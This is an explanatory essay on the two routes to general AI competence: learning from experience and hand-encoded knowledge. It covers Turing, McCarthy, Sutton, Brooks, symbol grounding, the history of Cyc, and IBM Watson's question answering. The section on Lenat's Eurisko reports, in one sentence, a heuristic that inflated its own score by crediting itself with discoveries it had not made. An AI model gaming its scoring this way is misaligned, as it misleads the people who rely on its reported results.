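# Learning general competence from sensory experience, compared with building knowledge in by hand

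## The two routes to general competence and the terms of the dispute

General competence, in artificial intelligence, is the ability of one system to handle a wide range of tasks, including many that its designers did not foresee. Researchers have pursued it by two routes since about 1950. In the first, a machine starts out knowing little and learns the rest from its senses and its own actions, roughly as a child does. In the second, people write down what they know in a form that a program can use, or connect existing databases and programs, and the program reasons over the result. Almost all working systems combine the two, so the dispute is about where most of the knowledge should come from.

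### Turing's child machine and McCarthy's advice taker

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the learning route at the end of the paper that introduced the imitation game, the conversational test that now bears his name. Turing (1950) started from the cost of the alternative. He guessed that a program good enough for the game would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage, and he put his own output at about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people might therefore finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (The sum works, if nobody takes a day off: it comes to about 1.1 billion digits.)

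Turing wanted a quicker method, and proposed to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He hoped the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the advantage that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can fix it directly.

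Part of the machine's education would use rewards and punishments. Actions that came just before a reward would become more likely, and those just before a punishment less likely. Turing pointed out that a teacher with no other way to communicate can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. So he also wanted some kind of language in which the teacher could give the machine orders.

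Turing also thought that education requires two-way communication but no particular sense organ, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence. He waited until the paper's last lines to suggest giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He offered this alongside chess as another place to start. His 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which likened the infant cortex to an "unorganized machine", had given the body a larger role. The roboticist Rodney Brooks draws attention to a passage in it about a robot with television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, controlled by a large computer some distance away.

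John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was the first to state the other route clearly. He presented a program he called the advice taker at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 (proceedings published in 1959). In a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative sentence gives an order, as almost everything in an ordinary program does. A declarative sentence states a fact, such as "the car is at home", and the program works out what that fact implies for its task. Someone can therefore add to the program's knowledge by adding a sentence, without changing the rest of the program.

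Turing had already considered a similar approach, in which the child machine would start with a complete system of logical inference and a store filled mostly with propositions, such as established facts, conjectures, theorems and statements by an authority. He thought opinions might differ on how much to build in, and he did not settle the matter.

In practice, McCarthy's route became *knowledge engineering*, in which people write facts and rules into a system in a formal language. The largest attempt, Cyc, began in 1984. A lighter form is the *knowledge graph*, a database of entities joined by named relations, such as (Paris, capital of, France). *Integration* means connecting separate databases, programs and tools through links that people design, so that they act as one system.

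### Learning by observation and learning by action

*Experience* means the sequence of a system's own observations, actions and any rewards, as opposed to text that people have written. Observations such as video, sound and touch that arrive in time order form a *sensory stream*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, defines experience strictly. His lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI* exclude supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that people have labelled, because such examples are special training data rather than part of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world.

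Experience can teach in two ways, and Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give a formula for each. The first is learning by observation:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a piece of data from some source $\mathcal{D}$, say a two-second video clip. A procedure splits it into a part that the network receives, $x_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it has to predict, $x_{\text{tar}}$, such as the first and second halves of the clip. The network $f_\theta$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, called weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction is from the target, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible. This is called *self-supervised learning* when the target is a hidden or future part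 of the data itself, so that nobody has to label anything.

The second is learning by action, or *reinforcement learning*, which means finding out by trial and error which actions bring more reward over time:

$$\text{maximise over } \pi:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

At each time step $t$, up to a last step $T$, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$ that depends on the state and the action. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows that policy. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

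In the first formula, nothing the learner does affects which data it gets. In the second, each action helps determine the next state, and therefore the data the learner gets next. Most of the strengths and weaknesses that Dupoux and colleagues list follow from this difference. Learning from observation scales well to huge datasets and yields abstractions that transfer to new tasks, but it provides no way to choose what data to collect next and makes it hard to tell correlation from cause. Learning through action can find solutions that nobody has shown the agent, but it often takes an enormous number of attempts and depends on a well-specified reward, which natural settings seldom provide.

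Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a borrowed example. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict the sequence green, yellow, red. When the light breaks, the system has no basis for deciding what to do, because it has only tracked the sequence and never tried to change it.

The two modes can help each other. A *world model* is a learned predictor of what will come next, often given an action. An agent with a world model can use it to test plans before acting, and the agent's actions can produce the observations that would improve the model most.

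### Four claims for experience

The case for the learning route comes down to four claims.

1. The knowledge that general competence needs is too large, and too much of it is tacit, for people to write down.
2. A sensory and interactive stream contains that knowledge.
3. General learning methods can extract it at a feasible cost.
4. Learning must continue, because the world changes and exceeds any fixed store.

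It is possible to accept one of these claims and reject the next. The argument for the first is as old as Turing's proposal for a child machine. Turing noted that a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one, and then meet a light that shows both. He agreed that no set of rules could cover every such case, but denied that this shows people are not machines. Behaviour may follow laws that nobody, even the person behaving, can state. That is a fair description of tacit knowledge, and if much of competence is tacit, interviewing experts will not extract it.

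In his slides, Sutton supports the second claim by arguing that experience is an agent's only access to the world, so whatever an agent knows must have come through it. This leaves out anything that evolution or a designer built in beforehand. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gives an everyday example. A boy called Augie receives only photons on his retinas and disturbances of air at his eardrums, yet he ends up making predictions about plant-eating titanosaurs. But what reached his eyes and ears about titanosaurs came from other people, in talk and presumably in pictures. A child's experience is full of such testimony, and the example leaves open how much the child would learn without it.

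The third claim is about how much experience learning requires. Children show that some learner can become generally competent from a modest amount of data, though a child is not a blank network running a general learning method. For artificial agents, the obvious concern is the large number of trials that Dupoux and colleagues report they need. Turing's point that a reward carries little information partly explains this need.

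Dupoux and colleagues support the fourth claim by arguing that real data always contain cases that no training set covered, and that the mix of cases keeps shifting, so a larger training set does not solve the problem. Rafiee and Sutton add the Big World Hypothesis, which is that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it and will therefore seem to the agent to be always changing. On this view, a system needs *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from new data during use without starting again. Sutton and David Silver have built a research programme around agents of this kind.

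Neural networks are bad at continual learning by default. They suffer from *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier skills when training moves to new data, and from *loss of plasticity*, a decline in the ability to learn anything new after long training. Engineers commonly reduce forgetting with a *replay buffer*, a store of past data that they mix into later training. The premise of the fourth claim doesn't by itself favour learning, because people can update a database too, so the question is whether they can update it fast enough.

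### The case for supplying knowledge

Defenders of built-in knowledge have three arguments. The deepest is that experience alone doesn't determine what to learn. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and a ball rolls out at the far side. It may be the same ball, or the first may have vanished and another appeared. The visible frames fit both accounts equally well, so the learner needs some other reason to prefer the first. A *built-in prior*, which is knowledge or structure that a designer or evolution supplies before learning starts, can provide that reason.

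In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) argued that evolution has very likely equipped children to interpret what they sense in terms of persistent objects, which continue to exist when nobody perceives them and usually move from one place to another through the points in between. In later slides, McCarthy attacked the blank-slate "Lockean baby", named after the philosopher John Locke, and bet that working out the existence of three-dimensional objects from nothing would be "a lengthy process".

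This dispute continues an old one between empiricists, who trace knowledge to the senses, and nativists, who think much of it is innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, people widely agreed until the 1950s that the empiricists had won, which may partly explain why Turing found the image of a mostly blank notebook so natural. Opinion has since shifted, and even Dupoux and colleagues, who firmly favour learning, accept that no animal starts from a randomly initialised network.

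McCarthy's argument supports building in a modest amount of structure about objects and motion, but it doesn't by itself justify an encyclopaedia of facts. Defenders of the larger store argue that supplying known facts takes less work than rediscovering them. A knowledge graph can hold the capital of France in one line, while a robot exploring Paris could take a long time to learn it from its cameras. They add that people can read a written fact, find a mistake in it and correct it. Turing conceded that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas a person using a computer in the normal way aims at a clear picture of its state at every moment.

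### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Sutton (2019) argued from history in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that became the standard text for the learning side. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers act as if their computing power were fixed. Adding human knowledge of the problem is then one of the only ways to improve results, and it works at first. Later the gains level off, computers get much faster, and a general method that can use the extra computation does better. Sutton named two methods that seem to scale without limit, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning. He concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that designers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

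He gave four main examples. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Some twenty years later, search succeeded in Go too, combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features.

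Sutton's four examples (chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision) support the view that computation beats encoded expertise, but they are weaker evidence about learning from experience. By Sutton's own account, learning played no big part in the 1997 chess program, and the speech and vision systems learned from datasets that people had assembled. Only Go is a clear case of a system learning from its own actions, and Go has exact rules and a definite winner.

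Brooks replied within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argued that these systems still relied on human ingenuity, only in a different place. His first example was the convolutional network, the standard image recogniser of the time. Sutton had mentioned convolution in passing as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still use. Brooks considered it central because people had designed the front end of these networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and learning that fact from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

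Brooks also cited a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge colour under changing light. Brooks sees collecting and labelling more images to fix the error as another way of building knowledge in. He wanted all the data and power that networks use to be counted too. People may need only a handful of examples where networks need billions, and the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

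Brooks seems right that the human work had moved, and Dupoux and colleagues reached much the same conclusion seven years later from the other side of the dispute. They argue that experts choose the data, the losses and the training recipe, so current AI "outsources" its learning to those experts. But Brooks's reply gives little support to the advice taker. None of his six points is a case in which written facts beat a learned system, and a convolutional layer is very different from a list of propositions. His reply does give readers a reason to ask, when someone reports that a system learned a skill from scratch, who chose the architecture, gathered the data and wrote the reward.

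### Grounding, and the awkward position of text

Another objection to written knowledge concerns what the symbols mean. *Grounding* is the link between a symbol or word and the things it stands for in the world. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how a program that handles symbols purely by their shape could ever have that link, except in the mind of the person reading the output. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would face the same problem, because every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Attaching a camera does not easily solve this, because picking out the objects that the symbols refer to is most of the difficulty. Harnad proposed building from the senses up. A system would first form analogue copies of what its senses receive, then learn the features that reliably separate horses from everything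 else, then attach the name "horse" to the result. It could combine names grounded in this way to describe things it had never seen, such as a zebra as a "striped horse". He thought neural networks might well learn the features, and he described his proposal as a hybrid of learning and symbols.

Language models learn by the first formula above, but from text instead of a sensory stream. Linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues more narrowly that text contains the relations among concepts, which a model can recover, but not the content of those concepts.

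Others reply that for words like "justice" or "prime number" the relations may be most of the meaning, and that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without perceptual contact because their community already uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews these replies and cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds some evidence from inside the networks. It traces how models use information about the surroundings to predict the matching words, and locates the mechanism mainly in the middle layers. This mechanism links a represented scene to a word, though a philosopher could still ask whether the representation refers to anything in the world.

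*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the models as getting round the grounding problem by relying on text whose writers had already solved it for themselves. Language models therefore fit neither route cleanly. A general method extracted their knowledge without anyone writing it in as rules, as the learning side predicted, but that knowledge came from other people's writing rather than the system's own senses. A model's weights also don't normally change once it is in use, though it can adapt to its current input, which is called *in-context learning*. Engineers surround the model with a *scaffold* (benchmark makers also say *harness*), a program that manages its memory, tools and turns. Language models even cast the first of the four claims differently, since much of the knowledge that was hard to state as formal rules had already been written down in ordinary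 prose.

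## Cyc: forty years of entering common sense by hand

Cyc is an attempt to write down common sense in a formal language. It bears most directly on the first claim for experience, that people cannot write down all the knowledge that general competence needs. Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford to start the project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and led it until his death in 2023. His group became a company, Cycorp, in 1995. Cycorp has published little about its results, and much of what outsiders know comes from Liu's *Cyc*, a hostile but detailed history published in 2025. Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence.

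### Two discovery programs that ran out of steam

Before Lenat advocated entering facts by hand, he tried to build a program that would make discoveries by itself. This was the Automated Mathematician (AM), his doctoral project of 1976. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth exploring. One heuristic was that a concept with very few examples may have a more interesting, looser version. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with a score, and worked on the highest-scoring one. It arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). Lenat supplied the familiar names when he recognised what AM had found.

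AM then slowed down and drifted into trivial arithmetic. Lenat attributed this to the fact that each discovery used about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. The number of discoveries therefore roughly equaled the number of heuristics, and AM could not create new heuristics.

Its successor, Eurisko, could produce new heuristics. It is best known for winning a 1981 tournament of the space-combat game *Traveller*, in which players designed a fleet on a fixed budget. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, but Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit, since he went through the overnight results every morning and deleted the bad heuristics. One heuristic had reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever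 the system found something valuable. But Eurisko eventually stopped making discoveries too, because it had a limited number of rules for producing heuristics.

Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can draw analogies from everything they know, and that a program would need a similar store of knowledge before it could keep learning. The evidence for this was thin. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that the published description of AM was too vague to show that the heuristics produced its results, and Lenat never released the code. Even if his accounts of the two programs are accurate, they show only that a few hundred hand-written heuristics eventually stop producing new results, which doesn't establish that millions of facts would fix the problem.

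### The plan: type first, read later

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described a remedy for the brittleness of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules and fail badly outside their narrow field. For example, a medical program might have the rule that if a patient answers yes to "do you have x?", the patient has x. The rule fails when a patient lies about drug use. A programmer can add an exception for that case, but there will always be more exceptions to add.

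They proposed connecting the rule to general knowledge about conversation. Asking is a kind of communicating, which requires that the listener understand the message and that the speaker want to convey it. Answering also requires an accurate memory. Cyc could generate the exceptions automatically by negating each requirement. The patient might have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or misremembered.

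The same store would make further learning easier, since people mostly learn a new thing by relating it to something they already know. So Cyc was a plan for a learning machine with an enormous built-in prior, much like Turing's child machine with a store of propositions.

The team planned to first encode about 400 encyclopaedia articles, each of a different type, along with the unstated knowledge a reader needs to understand them. To understand an article on coke, the fuel, a reader must already know that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that people only run an industrial process if the output is worth more than the input. A larger staff would then add some 30,000 articles by copying and editing the most similar existing entries. At one paragraph per person per day, the team estimated this would take 150 person-years, which is about right for 30,000 short articles and 200 working days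 a year. They expected the number of new common-sense concepts per article to fall from dozens to about 0.1. If progress was good enough, a language program might let Cyc "read" some of the remaining articles.

Cyc's plan left out perceptual knowledge, such as what a scene looks like. Nearly forty years later, Lenat and Marcus still doubted that even English could express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener (*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, 2023). For the dispute with the learning side, Cyc therefore tests only whether people can write down the part of common sense that fits into sentences.

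### How Cyc stores knowledge

Cyc at first resembled a modern knowledge graph, with an entry for each concept and slots for its properties. The team found this too weak. Lenat and his co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, give the example of "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is identical, but all Swedes share one king and they don't all share one mother. Logic separates the two by the order of "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀). If $y$ is any Swede:

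$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\text{king}(x,y) \qquad \text{but} \qquad \forall y\,\exists x\;\text{mother}(x,y)$$

By the late 1980s the team had switched to its own language, CycL, which can express this distinction. CycL also allows statements about other statements, so it can express what one person hopes another believes.

The basic unit of CycL is the *term*, which stands for a thing or a class of things. An *assertion* combines terms into a statement. In slightly simplified notation, `(isa Socrates Human)` means that Socrates is a human, and `(genls Human Animal)` means that all humans are animals. A rule is an assertion with variables in it. Most assertions are true only by default, so Cyc can conclude that Pingu the bird can fly and withdraw the conclusion when somebody adds that Pingu is a penguin.

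Even ordinary sentences took some thought to encode. Cyc treats an act of giving as an object in its own right and attaches each detail to it with a separate assertion. Someone can later add that the giving happened in August or in a library, which would be impossible if "give" linked exactly a giver, a receiver and a gift.

Every assertion also belongs to a context, or *microtheory*. "Socrates is alive" is true in the context of 450 BC and false in the context of 1995. A microtheory for Christian belief and one for Islamic belief can contradict each other on whether God has a son, while both inherit what the two religions share from a more general one. In ordinary logic a single contradiction lets you prove anything, but with microtheories the assertions only have to be consistent within each context. Microtheories also make more work for the people entering assertions. By 2010 Cyc had over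 20,000 of them, some 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and outside researchers reported that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to pick the right one.

To decide what to enter, Cycorp's staff looked for places where a writer relies on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", it refers to the barn. A reader can tell because horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff entered facts like these, making each as general as they could while keeping it true by default ("animals have heads"). Once Cyc had a biological taxonomy, a single rule that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other replaced about a hundred million separate statements, such as that no moose is a mouse.

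### How it reasons, and one inference in full

Reasoning quickly was the harder engineering problem. A general theorem prover can in principle work on anything in CycL, but Lenat and Marcus describe it as extremely slow. Cyc therefore keeps extra copies of its knowledge in specialised forms, each with a fast reasoner that handles only one kind of problem. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would follow a long chain of "is located in" links. One of the specialised reasoners has computed all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. On each problem, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress takes a step, and then all of them try again on what is left.

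Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. When it was too slow at a customer's task, the staff would show its reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoided so much work. The staff often turned the answer into another reasoner. About a decade before the 2023 paper, the team noticed that the general prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and switched it off. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

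That result fits poorly with a simple reading of Sutton's bitter lesson, since computers had become vastly faster and the general method still hadn't caught up. But it offers little support for Lenat's side either, because Cycorp's staff had to hand-build the methods for using the knowledge as well as the knowledge itself.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning with a small question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? In logic, $p$ is a person, $d$ is $p$'s daughter, $e$ is an event in which $d$ walks, $p$ sees $e$, and there is no earlier event in which $d$ walks. Cyc also needs some rules of thumb, such as that people love their children:

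$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{isa}(x,\text{Person}) \land \text{parent}(x,y)\big) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)$$

With five more rules of this kind, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, so $d$ is $p$'s child.
2. People love their children, so $p$ loves $d$.
3. If you see an event, you know who did what, so $p$ knows that $d$ walked.
4. This was $d$'s first step, which is a significant accomplishment.
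5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so $p$ is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy, so $p$ is smiling.

The program starts by assuming that $p$ is *not* smiling, and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. It can then print the whole chain of reasoning, including the source of each fact, to answer "why?".

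The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true, so a conclusion becomes less certain with each rule it depends on. If each of six rules independently held 95% of the time, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus mention that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step independently held 99% of the time, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time. This overstates the problem, because many real steps are certain or nearly so, but a long argument can still be hard to trust even when each step is easy to check.

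### What the assertions cost

According to a 1995 progress report, about a million assertions had been entered by hand in about 100 person-years, or about 10,000 per person-year. Liu's totals of 30 million assertions and 2,000 person-years come to 15,000 per person-year, at a little under $7 per assertion. On these figures, output per person-year rose by only half in almost thirty years.

But the two counts measure different work. The 1995 figure is for re-entering knowledge in CycL after the change of language, when the staff had presumably already done much of the thinking. The 2,000 person-years include programmers as well as the people who wrote assertions. Assertions also vary in difficulty. Around 1990, the team estimated 80 minutes for a single rule, including the time to work it out and debug it. In a later database about terrorism, a lightly trained analyst could enter up to 100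 assertions an hour, over a hundred times faster, but many of them were simple facts such as the year a group began. A raw count also undervalues good work, because the taxonomy rule counts as one assertion.

Cost per assertion is a somewhat better measure of progress. By 2002 Cyc had cost about 60 million dollars and held about 1.5 million assertions, or 40 dollars each. If the later totals are right, the next 28.5 million cost about 5 dollars each, an eightfold fall. Liu's estimates by period are 5 dollars up to 2010 and 70 cents after 2015, which are hard to reconcile with an overall average of nearly 7 dollars but show a fall of similar size. Some of this may be because new entries became easier to add as the store grew, as Lenat predicted. Liu suggests another explanation, that many recent assertions came from work for particular customers, and business rules that somebody has already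 written down are easier to formalise.

On either measure, human labor still limited how fast Cyc grew. If Cyc had started learning by reading, assertions per person-year should have risen sharply and kept rising. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus still described a process in which someone checked every axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base.

### The takeover that kept moving

Lenat often compared the work to priming a pump. He expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would start to learn on its own, first through reading and conversation, and later by running experiments.

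| Year | Size at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About 1 million assertions | Reading becomes quicker than hand entry at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million, now in CycL | Learning by reading and discovery begins within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, with help from the public, and all that humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | The pump is 95% primed |

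The forecasts of 1991 and 2015 imply that reading would take over once Cyc held about 10 million and 16 million assertions, respectively. Cyc has passed both thresholds, but reading didn't take over. This failure is more informative than an ordinary missed deadline because the team entered as much as Lenat had said it needed.

The obstacle was turning English into CycL. In 1994 the team reported that its grammar module could handle about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006, a system that combined several parsers with checks by Cyc itself produced sentences that human reviewers judged correct about half the time. At that rate a person still has to check everything, and automated reading was supposed to remove the need for that manual work. Translating CycL into stiff but readable English was much easier.

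Lenat had always said that understanding language takes a great deal of common sense, so Cyc's first attempts at reading were bound to be hard. But the store of knowledge he expected to be large enough was not. Cyc may have needed more. Liu suspects instead that much of what sentences convey can't be translated into a logical language, in which case more assertions would not have helped. Neural networks later learned to handle ordinary English without any such store, which is strong evidence against Lenat's view that learning couldn't begin until people had supplied one.

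### What customers used it for

Cycorp found paying customers. Until about 2010, roughly half its money came from the US government, mostly from military and intelligence agencies. From 2004 to 2008, Cycorp ran the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which covered more than 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. To query it, a user typed a question in English, Cyc offered possible translations into CycL, and the user clicked on the right ones.

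The Cleveland Clinic used a similar system from about 2007 to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives a sample query, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and reports that the system was meant to explain why it selected each patient. By then Lenat considered the general part of Cyc essentially done, and a new company, Lucid, was trying to sell it to hospitals and banks.

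The clinic project is also the best published argument that a general store is worth having. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, 0.5% of the total, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the store. If that's right, most of the work carried over from one field to another, as planned in 1985. But the figures are Cycorp's own, and they don't show that a simpler system without the general knowledge would have done worse. Some anonymous former employees, whose comments Liu quotes as unverified rumour, suspected that specialised solutions would have served certain clients just as well. They also recalled programmers hand-coding answers that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles.

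### Why there are so few outside tests

A fair comparison would need independent results, and there are very few. Ernest Davis and Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Several organisations had evaluated Cyc but kept the results private. A year later Davis asked Cycorp to pick any task and show Cyc doing it well. Lenat often cited Winograd schemas, puzzles much like the sentence about the horse's head, as a test of real understanding, but Liu found no published Cyc score on them.

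The main reason is that Cyc is a trade secret. Cycorp released a small part of it as OpenCyc in 2001 and a larger part for researchers, but withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 and the research version around 2019. It had taken most of its technical documentation offline by about 2016. Academics who got access found the system hard to use. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm, and suggests that its ideas may never have spread because it was closed.

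Given this secrecy, Cyc may be able to do more than outsiders have seen. But if the company had a convincing demonstration of common sense, it would have had strong reasons to publish it, especially after 2016, when it was looking for customers.

### The case for Cyc, and what language models might take from it

After Lenat's death, Marcus wrote that Cyc was a pioneering experiment "that never fully gelled", neither a success nor a failure. He didn't expect anyone to use it as a replacement for a language model. He thought Lenat had chosen the right problem, but that someone would have to find another way to solve it. He also pointed out that very few AI companies last forty years. Cycorp's survival doesn't show that Cyc achieved general competence, though. In 2018, at a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp's speaker called the company "the last surviving large expert system company".

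Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group has used Cyc's representations for decades, made a stronger defence in an email that Marcus quotes. He credited Cyc with the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can scale to significant portions of common sense. Industry now has databases with billions of facts, but in his view none can express as wide a range of human thought as Cyc can. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world, but treated how to encode and use it as an open question.

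In 2023 Lenat and Marcus compared Cyc with its new rival, the language model. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, among them explaining its answers, revising its beliefs when new information arrives, and keeping track of where its knowledge came from. They argued that language models lacked most of these and that Cyc had engineering solutions for all of them. Their examples came from the chatbots of the time, one of which couldn't determine whether Romeo dies in the play just after describing his suicide. Such examples date quickly, but the point about sources has lasted better, because every step of a Cyc argument leads back to a particular assertion that a person can inspect and correct.

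They proposed using each system to check the other. They would be suspicious of a language model's claim if no logical argument supported it, and equally suspicious of a logical conclusion that hardly ever appears in anything people have written. The second check would help with the long arguments above, in which small doubts accumulate. They also thought language models could help translate between English and CycL, the task on which Cyc's own plan to learn by reading had stalled.

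This was a real concession, because Lenat had originally planned to enter knowledge by hand first to make learning possible. Now a system that had already learned from raw text would do the reading, and the hand-entered knowledge would check the result. Outsiders have had little chance to test this combination with Cyc itself. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* adds two abilities to the list of 16, but notes that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and uses another method of commonsense reasoning instead. Cycorp was still in business in 2025, supported by commercial work, mostly the kind of expert systems and database integration that larger firms also sell.

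## Watson and knowledge graphs: joining existing sources into one system

Integration starts from what encyclopaedias, databases and web pages already contain, whereas Cycorp's staff wrote down what encyclopaedias leave out. Engineers connect these sources so that a program can find the right information when somebody asks for it. This avoids most of the work of entering facts by hand, although connecting the sources still takes a great deal of effort. It also weakens the first claim for experience, that there is too much knowledge for people to write down, at least for knowledge that people have already recorded in some form.

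The best-known attempt is Watson, which IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which contestants race to press a buzzer and lose money for wrong answers. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, says his team worked intensively for almost four years before Watson beat two human champions in January 2011. One of them, Ken Jennings, had won 74 games in a row. Watson could not use the web during play, and IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, so the match tested only knowledge expressed in text.

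### One clue, step by step

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains part of the system using the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson first analyses the grammar and looks for the *focus*, the part of the clue that the answer could replace to make a complete statement, which here is "he". It also looks for a word that indicates the type of answer, such as "country".

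Next, Watson searches its text and databases and extracts several hundred possible answers. It extracts this many because the later steps can only choose from this list. The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions, so the later steps could get at most about 85% of questions right. Quick tests then cut the list to about 100.

For each remaining candidate, Watson runs a new search that includes the candidate's name. With "Nixon", it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rate how well the evidence supports the candidate. One counts the words the clue and the sentence share, giving rare words more weight. Another looks for long matching sequences, such as the date. These two can hardly separate Nixon from Ford, since both names are in the same sentence. A third scorer compares who did what to whom.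 The clue describes the person who received the pardon, and in the sentence that person is Nixon.

Some scorers use simple reasoning about time and place. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. Watson could rule out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

Finally, Watson merges candidates that are the same thing under different names, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe. It then combines each candidate's scores into a single confidence value, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. People designed the scorers, but IBM trained this last stage on questions with known answers, so Watson learned how much weight to give each scorer for each kind of question. Watson uses the confidence value, along with the state of the game, to decide whether to buzz.

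### Why database lookup answered so few clues

Watson's sources included DBpedia and YAGO, two databases that store facts much as a knowledge graph does. In principle, Watson could use them to skip most of the steps above. One clue is about which two states you could enter by crossing Florida's northern border. Watson can turn this into the query `borders(Florida, ?x, north)` and look up the answer.

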